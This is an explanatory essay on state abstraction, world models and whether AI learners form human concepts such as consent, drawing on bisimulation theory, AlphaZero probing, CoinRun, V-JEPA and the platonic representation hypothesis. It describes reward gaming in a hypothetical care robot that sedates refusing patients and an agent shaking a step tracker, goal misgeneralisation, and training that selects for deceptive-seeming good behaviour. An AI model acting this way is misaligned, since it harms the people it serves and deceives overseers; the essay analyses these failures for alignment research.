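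### When two situations can count as one

A robot's camera almost never produces the same image twice, so to learn anything the robot has to treat many different situations as the same. When an agent groups situations this way, the grouping is called a state abstraction. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* gives the example of a room with dishes in it. For a cleaning robot, it matters where the dishes are and how dirty they are, but not what the wallpaper looks like.

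Some groupings lose information that the agent needs. The standard condition for a grouping that loses nothing is called bisimulation. An agent can put two situations s and s′ in the same group if, for every action a,

R(s, a) = R(s′, a)

P(G | s, a) = P(G | s′, a) for every group G

Here R is the expected immediate reward, and P(G | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to some situation in group G. The second line only requires the chances of reaching each group to match, ignoring distinctions inside the group, as *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains. Two rooms with different wallpaper can therefore count as one situation, even though each will still have its own wallpaper a minute later.

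An agent can earn just as much reward without a distinction that changes neither the reward nor the chances of reaching each group of situations. Bisimulation, which ignores only such distinctions, is the strictest of the usual ways to group situations, according to *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes two that discard more. One keeps situations apart only if the best achievable reward after some action differs between them, and the other only if they call for different actions. Under a related principle, value equivalence, a learned model of the environment has to predict correctly how much reward certain ways of acting will bring, but not what the environment will look like.

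These conditions describe what an agent can ignore without doing worse. A network may still retain a useless distinction by accident, just as a random network could separate harmful requests from harmless ones by their wording. But training on reward does not favor keeping or using such a distinction.

### A care robot that learns "likely to struggle"

Suppose a hospital trains a care robot to move patients from their beds to wheelchairs. The robot gets a reward of 1 for moving a patient and 0 for leaving the patient alone, and the episode ends after either choice. Patients who refuse to be moved struggle 30 percent of the time, and a struggle reduces the reward by 2.

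| Patient | Agreed to the move | Chance of a struggle | Expected reward for moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake and willing | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Awake and refusing | No | 30% | 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Sedated, never agreed | No | 0 | 1 |

Each action ends the episode whoever the patient is, so the robot can distinguish patients only by reward. The willing patient and the sedated one bring the same reward for every action, so the robot can merge them without loss, but it has to keep the refusing patient separate. It therefore groups patients by whether they are likely to struggle rather than by whether they consent.

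On a ward without sedated patients, the robot would prefer willing patients to refusing ones, and a visitor might reasonably conclude that it respected their wishes. The robot would also misclassify a patient who has agreed but whose muscle spasms resist it 30 percent of the time, grouping them with those who refuse.

If the robot keeps only enough information to choose the best action, it loses even this distinction, because moving the patient beats leaving them alone in all three cases. If the penalty for a struggle rises to 4, moving a refusing patient is worth 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so the robot leaves such patients alone, but moving the sedated patient is still worth 1, so the robot still does it.

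The higher penalty can even make things worse, because the robot has learned to avoid struggles and sedation is one way to do that. Suppose the robot can give a sedative that prevents a struggle but reduces its reward by 0.1. Sedating a refusing patient and then moving them is worth 0.9. That is 0.5 more than moving them awake at the original penalty, and 0.9 more than leaving them alone, the robot's next best option at the higher penalty.

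The hospital could instead subtract reward whenever the robot moved somebody who hadn't agreed. Then the robot would have to keep the distinction, but something outside the robot would first have to determine who had agreed, so the concept would come from whoever designed the reward.

Proposals for real agents face the same difficulty. Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable quantities such as profit, exam results or heart rate. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes considers their example of an agent that is rewarded for improving a user's fitness, as measured partly by the number of steps the user takes. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the agent could get more reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Recorded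 steps can occur without exercise, just as a lack of struggle can occur without consent.

Silver and Sutton also suggest adjusting the reward in response to feedback, such as how satisfied the user is. That would correct some of these mismatches. On the ward, though, the user giving feedback might be the manager who wants patients moved quickly, and a sedated patient can't give feedback at the time.

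### A complaint the next morning

A world-model agent could have a reason to keep the distinction that the care robot discards. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" covers many things, from learned simulators to video generators, and that such a model only needs to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. In one common design, one network compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, and a second has to reconstruct the observation and the reward from that list. Such a model has to encode the wallpaper because it is part of the image.

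Suppose the hospital's recordings continue after the move, and half of the sedated patients agreed to sedation beforehand. The next morning, 10 percent of the patients who agreed complain, as do 60 percent of those who didn't. If a model merges the two groups, the best prediction it can make is a 0.35 probability of complaint for every patient. Its average loss, calculated as for language models, is 0.65, compared with 0.50 for a model that distinguishes the groups. Training on prediction therefore encourages a model to represent whether the patient agreed, although the robot's original reward does not.

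This works only if the earlier recordings contain some sign of who agreed, such as a conversation before the sedation, and not just an image of a sleeping patient. The model also has to predict the complaint itself. If complaints never affect the reward, an agent that groups situations by bisimulation can merge a morning with a complaint and a morning without one, and then it no longer has to represent who agreed.

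Prediction alone doesn't make the complaint matter to the agent. The model represents the complaint, just as it represents breakfast, because it appears in the recordings. A planner that uses the model and receives a reward of 1 for each patient moved will move the sedated patients who never agreed, even though it correctly predicts that many of them will object.

Learning what people want doesn't make an agent want to help them. Byrnes points out that hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking. In his view, most people differ from such an agent because their brains make fitting in and following norms rewarding in themselves, and nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that does the same.

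If the hospital subtracted 1 for each complaint, moving a sedated patient would be worth 0.9 if the patient had agreed and 0.4 if not. The planner would then have a reason to distinguish the two cases, but only to avoid complaints. It would still choose to move a patient who never agreed and is too ill to complain over a willing patient who complains about everything.

Some world models predict their own compressed description of the next observation instead of reconstructing the image, which lets them ignore unpredictable detail such as the movement of leaves. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that this objective has a trivial solution, in which the network can describe every situation as 0 and so predict the next description perfectly. Designers have to add something to prevent this collapse, and what they add affects which distinctions between situations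 the model keeps.

### What general agents have to know about their environment

An agent with many goals must keep more information than the care robot, which has only one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if its designers didn't give it one.

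The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose refusing patients struggle 30 percent of the time. Give an agent the goal "move ten refusing patients, and either have at most two of them struggle or have more than two struggle", and make it commit to one of the alternatives with its first action. The probability that at most two struggle is 0.38, so a competent agent chooses "more than two". If the goal uses three instead of two, the probability of "at most three" is 0.65, so the agent should choose that. We can infer from where its choice switches that it has learned a rate of about 30 percent. Similar goals can recover the probability of every other transition from the agent's choices alone.

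In the theorem, n is the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is the most by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible, as a fraction of the best. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the struggle rate is 0.3, an agent that handles 101 sub-goals and falls at most 10 percent short must have learned the rate to within about 0.07. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states. The method recovered fairly accurate models even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

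The theorem allows large gaps in an agent's world model. The same agent's estimate for an event with a probability of 0.001 could be off by 0.005, almost five times the true figure, so its estimates may contain no information about rare harms. Agents that only pursue immediate outcomes don't need a world model, and the care robot is close to that case because its episode ends after one action. The theorem also shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent plans with it.

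The original proof assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, which is rarely true of consent. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption and also covers agents that act partly at random, provided that they fall less than 50 percent short of the best possible performance. The result still requires goals that refer to the real state of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the hidden facts. For example, an agent has to track agreement to succeed at "move only patients who agreed", but not to succeed at "finish the shift with no complaint on file".

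An agent could have a complete probabilistic model of its environment without forming human categories. For example, it could know exactly how each patient would respond to each action without grouping theft, assault and unwanted treatment together as wrongs. Showing that an agent has formed such a category requires examining its internal representations.

### Chess without human games

What an agent can learn also depends on whether its experience includes people. A program that learns by playing against itself never encounters anyone. A robot that films an empty warehouse gets plenty of evidence about gravity and shelves, but none about refusal. Recordings of human life show people refusing, apologising and helping one another.

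The best-studied case of self-play is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with random moves, learned chess from the rules and the results of games against itself, and became better than any human player. Its network estimates the likely result of a position and the best next moves, and a search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They trained probes on positions from 100,000 human games, which AlphaZero had never encountered. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as having both bishops, to the overall evaluation of a position by Stockfish, a chess program with human-written evaluation rules. As controls, they trained the same kind of probe directly on the board description, and trained others to predict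 random numbers instead of a concept.

Many concepts, such as whether the opponent threatened checkmate, were easier to read from AlphaZero's activations than from the board, so the network was computing something relevant to them. The probes explained more than 75 percent of the variation between positions in Stockfish's overall evaluation. Many of the concepts began to appear at about the same time, roughly 32,000 steps into a million-step training run. AlphaZero's evaluations at first depended mainly on how many pieces each side had, and only later on factors such as king safety.

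The match was incomplete. Some concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, were hard to find at any stage. This might be because the probes could use only a small part of the network's activations. As with language models, a probe may also detect something that only correlates with a concept or that the network never uses.

The results fit the theory of state abstraction. Whether the opponent threatens checkmate affects who wins, and winning is AlphaZero's whole reward, so it can't treat positions that differ in this way as equivalent. Human players developed their concepts while trying to win the same game. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that a learner can form human concepts without human data, but only for concepts that serve a goal it shares with people. The rules of chess would not lead it to distinguish a fair opponent from a cheat, for example.

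AlphaZero also learned things that people hadn't. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) compared its activations on its own games with those on human games. The two sets of board positions were about equally varied, but in one late layer the activations spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The researchers searched for concepts that the directions from AlphaZero's games captured better, and kept only those they could also teach to another network.

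Researchers also tested whether AlphaZero uses such concepts when it plays. They took concepts from a set of strategic chess puzzles and steered the network along each concept's direction. This could make it better at solving the corresponding puzzles, which is evidence that it uses such directions to choose moves.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the new concepts. They solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

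| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, a bishop move provokes a pawn advance that looks harmless but weakens the black king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The players described such ideas as clever and sometimes unnatural, because many of the ideas went against the principles that chess players learn.

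The experiment was small. The percentages imply that the first player went from 0 to 5 correct answers out of 12, while the fourth improved by one puzzle out of 16. It had no comparison group, and the new puzzles may have been easier or harder than the old ones. Still, the experiment suggests that people can learn a machine's concept from examples when they have no word for it. These learners, though, were among the best players in the world and already shared most of AlphaZero's other chess concepts.

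### The coin at the end of the level

AlphaZero's reward in chess leaves little room for misunderstanding because a win counts the same in any position. In other environments, an agent can receive the right reward and still learn the wrong concept of what earned it.

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, skilfully avoiding the enemies.

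This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues something other than what earned reward in training. The care robot's problem was different because the hospital's reward was wrong from the start, whereas the reward in CoinRun was for the coin. But the explanation is similar. In the training levels, "at the coin" and "at the right-hand end" described the same situations, so nothing in training required the agent to distinguish them.

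The hospital could run into this problem even if it penalised the robot for moving anyone who hadn't agreed. If every such patient in training struggled, the robot could learn to avoid moving patients who struggle, earn a perfect score, and then move a sedated patient who hadn't agreed.

The agent in CoinRun also had no single clear substitute for the coin. It had two components, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward to expect. The critic gave high estimates near the wall at the end of a level, with or without a coin. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached it, but the actor kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it. The critic had learned something like "at the wall" and the actor something like "further right", so a probe that found the critic's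 concept would have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly.

An agent can also come to value a means to its goal. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had many chests and few keys. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them.

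Agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Both choices were consistent with the training, which never distinguished between colour and shape as the goal. The agents' preference for colour came from the network and the training method.

More varied training helps a great deal. Agents were much more likely to go for the coin when just 2 percent of the training levels had it in a random place. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of each level, and the agent pursued coins throughout the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that also trained on levels with the coin elsewhere but received no information about reward in those levels.

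A few sedated patients in the hospital robot's training, with the correct reward, might be enough to teach it not to judge consent by whether a patient struggles. But its designers would have to think of sedation first. In CoinRun, the researchers knew which two things to separate. Consent has many more possible substitutes, such as silence, politeness and signatures. If one of them always coincides with consent in training, the robot could learn it instead.

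### What video models learn about people

Recordings of human life might supply some of that variety without anyone having to plan it. Meta's V-JEPA models are the natural test case because they learn by predicting parts of videos, without captions or other labels. They predict compressed representations of the video rather than its pixels.

One V-JEPA model in *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) learned from video recorded by head-mounted cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months. The whole collection is about 868 hours long, or roughly ten weeks of a toddler's waking life. The larger V-JEPA 2 learned from about a million hours of video. Both kinds of recording show a great deal of human behaviour, but the models process only the images, so their input could include a nod or a hand pulling away but not somebody saying "yes".

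These models learn some physics. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) describes a test borrowed from research on infants, who look longer at events that shouldn't be possible. A model's "surprise" is the distance between the description it predicted and the one it computes from the actual video. Surprise should be higher if an object vanishes behind a screen than if it reappears. In *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), the largest version of the original V-JEPA averaged 74 percent across three such benchmarks, with scores ranging from 60 to 89 percent. Guessing would score 50.

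Predicting what people will do requires more than physics, because their actions depend on what they want and believe. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes physical world models from "mental world models", which represent people's beliefs, goals and intentions. The evidence that video prediction produces mental world models is much weaker than the evidence that it produces physical ones.

The most direct test is *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2025). Garcia and Isik showed 245 participants three-second clips of two people interacting, drawn three at a time from a set of 250. They asked participants to focus on what the people were doing and pick the odd one out. They used the 49,484 choices to work out how similar the clips seem to people, then checked whether clips that people find similar also have similar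 activations in each model.

Because people don't fully agree, even a perfect model could explain only about 21 percent of the variation in the test data. The two V-JEPA models explained 9 and 6 percent, and the best of the other video models explained 12 percent. A language model that processed only a one-sentence caption of each clip explained 13 percent, more than any of the video models, even though the participants had never seen the captions. The captions evidently preserved more of what people notice about an interaction than the video models did.

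Garcia and Isik then trained the video models further on people's choices for 200 of the clips, changing less than 2 percent of the parameters. On the other 50 clips, the better V-JEPA model now explained 17 percent of the variation. Training it to imitate the caption model instead worked less well, so the gain didn't come simply from copying language. Since the change was small, the network had probably already captured much of the relevant information, but organised it as people do only after training on their judgments. A world-model agent might likewise have much of the information behind a social concept without having the concept.

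Motion alone can carry a lot of social information. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), 200 people watched short animations and correctly judged 78 percent of the agents' goals and 89 percent of the relations between them. SIMPLE, a program designed for this task, was more accurate than the other programs tested and came closest to the human answers. So software can work out goals from movement, but this doesn't show that a system trained only to predict video would do so.

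Commercial video generators are a less pure test because they follow written prompts and have learned from text as well as video. If anything, this should give them an advantage. *SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted classic psychology experiments into prompts for these systems. One prompt describes a girl who sits crying beside a fallen ice cream while a woman stands nearby, and leaves out what happens next. Most people would expect the woman to comfort her. The systems often produced realistic scenes in which people's behaviour made little social sense.

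In *MindWorldBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person's beliefs affect what the person does in a generated video. They asked 11 systems to generate videos from a picture and a description of a person's state of mind, without saying what the person would do. For example, a man who wrongly believes that an object is in a certain box should open that box and find it empty. The videos were generally plausible as physical events, scoring between 3.8 and 4.6 out of 5 for common sense. But the person did what their state of mind implied in only 12 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the system.

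Some of these failures are hard to interpret, because the person in the video did nothing relevant. A more informative error is that the systems often predicted that people would act on the true state of the world instead of on what they believed. Small language models made the same mistake when predicting what a shopper would do about mouldy crisps she couldn't see. An agent that planned with such a model would struggle to recognise deception. If a doctor had lied to a patient about an operation, the model would tend to predict that she would object to it, as though she knew the truth. If she didn't object, the agent would have no good explanation.

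## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

What an agent learns depends on its rewards and data, so a robot and a language model could end up with quite different concepts. Some researchers expect them to share many concepts anyway, because there are few good ways to summarise the world. If so, an agent that has never processed a sentence might still have a concept close to the human concept of harm.

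### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. It doesn't need to know how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise wipes out such small effects before they reach the mouse. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review from 2023, uses this example to explain why different learners might form the same concepts. A robot trying not to step on the cat would need the same summary as the mouse, although its goal is different.

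AI safety researcher John Wentworth developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that a small summary captures most of the information about a system that is relevant to anything far away from it, and that many kinds of learner will use roughly the same summaries.

A weak form of the claim that different learners arrive at the same concepts is hard to deny, because most ways of discarding information are useless. No capable learner would track every third hair on a cat, for example. The stronger claim is that learners choose from a roughly discrete set of concepts. The review uses a rotating gear to illustrate how this could be false. One system might track the gear's speed and its temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. Each slight change in the weights would give a slightly different concept, so the number of near-duplicates would be unlimited. If moral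 concepts were like this, a learner could easily acquire Carlsmith's "schmonesty" instead of honesty.

The evidence in the review is mixed. Different image networks often develop similar components, and flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at particular angles. But BERT language models from separate training runs generalised differently. Small networks trained on the same mathematical problems also learned different representations, even with the same design and data order.

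### "Alignment by Default"

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth asks whether ordinary training could produce an AI that pursues human values, without any special method for specifying them. He uses the concept of a tree as an example. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain everything there is to know about its trees, but somebody would still have to work out which molecules made up a tree, so predictive power alone doesn't give a system a usable concept. Yet in networks trained to predict, a single neuron or direction often responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that a real network can't track every molecule, so it has to use summaries, and "tree" is a good one.

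Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way as "tree", and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. Human values seem less likely to be a shared concept, because evolution produced them as a jumble of rules of thumb that helped our ancestors reproduce, but he replies that a tree is also a jumble at the level of its cells. He put the chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would form a simple representation of human values at about 70 percent.

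The comparison with branches is the weakest part of the argument. Anyone can see how a tree branches, but people's values conflict with one another and differ between cultures, so there may be no single thing to represent. The things people value may also be easier for learners to represent than the values themselves. A system could have a good concept of health without representing how much freedom people would give up for it.

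Even if a system has such a representation, training still has to make the system act on it, and Wentworth is much less optimistic about this step. If people rate the system's actions, their ratings are only a proxy for what they want, because raters miss flaws and fall for flattery. With enough accurate data, the system can get the best scores by modelling the raters, including their mistakes.

Wentworth's hope depends on the ratings being noisy enough that the system can't learn the raters' quirks. Its existing representation of human values may then be the easiest way to predict what the raters will say. But the ratings also have to be good enough to lead the system to that representation, and Wentworth concedes that a level of quality that meets both conditions "may not even exist".

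He gave this path a 10 to 20 percent chance of working if the system does represent human values. His overall estimate was about 10 percent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He most expected it to fail through deception, which doesn't have to be intentional, because developers who keep whichever systems seem to behave well are selecting for the appearance of good behavior.

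Evidence from language models better supports the claim that learners form human concepts than the claim that training will select the intended one. Models form usable representations of harmfulness, but they also have concepts of flattery and of what graders reward, and training may select one of these proxies just as easily.

### Two runs of a thousand coin flips

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) replace the vague condition "relevant far away" with a precise one and prove what follows from it. A latent, such as the temperature of a gas, is something a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain its observations.

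Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent contains all the information in hers, whatever latent he uses. Hers must then be a natural latent Λ, which satisfies two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

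Mediation means that once you know Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after observing X₁. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip.

Suppose X₁ is 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias and X₂ is another 1,000. If the first run has 700 heads, you should expect about 700 in the second. But if you already know that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the first run doesn't help you predict the second, so the bias satisfies mediation. You can also estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from either run alone, so it approximately satisfies redundancy. If each run were a single flip, mediation would still hold but redundancy would fail, because one flip gives very little information about the bias.

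The central theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. The first latent contains all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, which includes the second latent because it can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone.

Bob might have no concept of bias and just remember the whole first run. His memory satisfies mediation trivially, because he can learn nothing more from the first run once he has all of it. His explanation is clumsy, but Alice can still calculate the bias from it. Bob could instead have remembered only the second run, so Alice needs a latent she can recover from either run. This is why only natural latents give her the guarantee.

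The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Wentworth and Lorell calculate how well the second run reveals whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain on average, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

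If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that two agents could communicate by attaching words to such latents, though the agents would still have to work out which word refers to which latent. The result also guarantees only that a translation exists, and finding it could be very hard. For example, Bob's latent might be a simulation of every molecule in the forest, from which Alice would have to extract the trees.

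### Consent as a natural latent

In the earlier hospital example, half of the sedated patients agreed beforehand. The next morning, 10 percent of those who agreed complain, compared with 60 percent of those who didn't. X₁ is a recording of the conversation before the sedation, and X₂ is whether the patient complains.

The conversation may reveal whether a patient agreed, but the complaint is a poor guide. Uncertainty about whether a given patient agreed is one bit before the morning and still averages 0.79 bits after we learn whether the patient complained, so redundancy fails badly. Observing more of what patients later say and do could help, just as more flips reveal a coin's bias. But a patient who dies, or never finds out what happened, leaves no such evidence.

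Mediation could also fail. An irritable patient may argue with the nurse beforehand and complain afterwards whether or not they agreed to the sedation. Agreement alone then doesn't explain why arguments and complaints go together, and any latent that does must include the patient's temper. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions, but a robot rewarded only for moving patients may not predict complaints at all.

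The general practice of asking for consent fits the conditions better than any single case does. If nurses nearly always ask first, and people object when they don't, each month of recordings reveals this rule, much as each run of coin flips reveals the coin's bias. An agent could learn the rule without language, but it would learn whatever rule the hospital followed. In a hospital that routinely ignored refusals, it would learn that refusals don't count.

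### Comparing photographs with captions

Drawing on experiments with real networks, Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a true reality behind appearances. They suggest three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

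To compare a vision network with a language model, they used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the 10 others with the most similar activations in the vision network. They then did the same for its caption in the language model and counted how many items appeared in both lists. The score is the average overlap:

S = (1/n) Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two lists for item i, k is the length of each list (10), and n is the number of items. If the two lists for a photo of a lighthouse share two items, that photo scores 0.2. Two unrelated networks would average about 0.01. Better language models matched vision networks more closely, but the scores reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a strong match.

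*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also proves that certain learners converge in an idealised world where each event produces exactly one image and one sentence. For these learners, the similarity between two observations a and b comes to reflect how much more often they occur together than chance would predict, or log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]. In the idealised world, this quantity is the same for two images as for the two matching sentences. Colours fit the theory well. Arranging colours by how often they occur together gives similar results for text and for images, and both arrangements resemble human colour perception.

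When a reviewer asked how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", Huh and colleagues agreed that networks can't converge on the same representations if they receive different information. They also don't expect special-purpose systems to converge. They add that developers often try to build human-like AI, which could make systems look alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

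### Fifteen million pictures

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. On many measures, wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the captions and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between a language model's ability and its match with vision networks then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the measure that counts shared neighbours. They conclude that networks are converging on which things they place close together, but not on how close.

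The agreement extends beyond near neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the items in each network into a single tree, using the shortest links possible. The trees from more capable models matched more closely in which items were linked, though much less closely in the lengths of the links.

A more serious problem for moral concepts is that the agreement is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbour may just be another vehicle. In a much larger collection, it may be a car in the same pose for a vision network, but a caption about the same model of car for a language model. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, and the agreement score for one pair of vision and language networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs trained on the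 same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score for images and text stayed stable only if the lists of neighbours grew along with the collection. The networks therefore share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. More detailed captions raised the score, but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) also reports that similarity measures easily distinguished matching images and captions from obvious mismatches, but could barely distinguish them from pairs whose captions were wrong only in the details.

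Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, doing better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer goes with a closer match to vision networks. Poor captions may explain much of this. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues compared 21 language models using detailed captions written by people in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026). The correlation between a model's general knowledge and its match with a vision network was 0.66, and still 0.59 after they shortened the captions to a tenth of their length. The best matches scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks trained on the same kind of data. But this study also used 1,024 images at a time, so it doesn't answer the objection about fine detail.

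Noise in the captions can change which model appears to match best. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), a model with 22 million parameters beat every 7-billion-parameter language model with one caption per item. After the researchers corrected for the peculiarities of individual captions, the smaller model fell behind one family of language models on a set of videos.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that a high score would not establish what a representation is about. In the original CoinRun levels, for example, the concepts "at the coin" and "at the right-hand end" could produce identical neighbours.

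These experiments also don't show what a learner would do without human influence, since people chose what to photograph for the web. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly tested the hypothesis on models that predict the results of actions, which are the kind a world-model agent needs.

### The odd one out

Networks could agree with each other without agreeing with people. To find out how people group objects, psychologists use the same odd-one-out task as Garcia and Isik. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes a dataset of 4.7 million such choices that 12,340 people made about 1,854 objects.

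Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, gave 162 vision networks photos of the same objects. They broke down the similarities each network found between the photos into 50 dimensions, such as how strongly a picture relates to food, and measured how widely the networks shared each dimension. People then examined the highest-scoring pictures for 1,059 of these dimensions. They found no recognisable theme in 78 percent of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most shared. Most of the widely shared dimensions involved a meaningful category rather than just a colour or texture. Networks with more shared dimensions also predicted people's similarity judgments better.

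This is good evidence that vision networks converge on many human categories of objects. Some networks learned from human labels or captions and others didn't, yet the type of training did not explain which networks had the most shared dimensions. But the convergence is only partial. The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54 on a 0-to-1 scale of agreement across networks, and the unshared dimensions contributed as much as the shared ones to how each network grouped the pictures.

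Models trained on text show a similar pattern. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compares language models' representations with more than 450,000 of the human odd-one-out choices and concludes that predicting words can produce human-like concepts.

The match looks weaker for social interactions. In Garcia and Isik's experiment, neither the video models nor the language model with captions came close to explaining as much as a perfect model could have. The studies use different measures, so this comparison is rough.

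### Concepts for other senses and other tasks

There are also good reasons to expect some learners to form concepts that people don't share. Koepke and colleagues draw on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that each species lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world consists of temperature differences, and a bat's consists of echoes. The psychologist James Gibson argued that what an animal can do also shapes what it perceives. A chair is something to sit on to an adult but four obstacles to a small cleaning robot. Ludwig Wittgenstein went further and wrote that we couldn't understand a lion even if it could talk.

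*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay published on a University of Chicago website, gives three reasons why advanced AI might think in unfamiliar terms. Many ways of dividing up the world may work equally well, other concepts may be more useful than ours for some tasks, and reality may be very different from our descriptions of it. New concepts take computing power to develop, but this will matter less as AI improves.

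According to the essay, concepts of everyday objects will probably stay recognisable, because the best way to predict what counts as a dog may be to use the features people use. Scientific concepts are more likely to change. Physics has replaced most of the ancient Greeks' concepts of matter, but we could still use their concept of a dog.

The essay puts concepts such as "pawn" in a separate group because people invent them for a purpose. Nobody would need the concept of a pawn before chess existed. AlphaZero's concepts overlap with those of human chess players, which fits this view because both played the same game. AlphaZero also formed concepts that grandmasters had to learn from its play.

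Another danger is that an AI could start with a human concept and later abandon it. The essay describes a hypothetical agent whose new theory of the world no longer includes human beings as a category. A principle about protecting human beings would then apply to nothing in the agent's model of the world.

### From objects to norms

Permission, like a pawn in chess but unlike a tree, exists only because of a human practice. People ask for permission, give it and object when others ignore it. A learner has a reason to form the concept only if its data or rewards depend on that practice.

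Agreement about objects is still useful, because an agent that can't recognise people, knives and wounds has little chance of recognising an assault. But surgery and stabbing both involve all three. Telling them apart takes a finer distinction within a broad category, and Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models stop agreeing at that level of detail. None of these similarity experiments tested moral distinctions directly, so applying the results to them is an inference from findings about objects.

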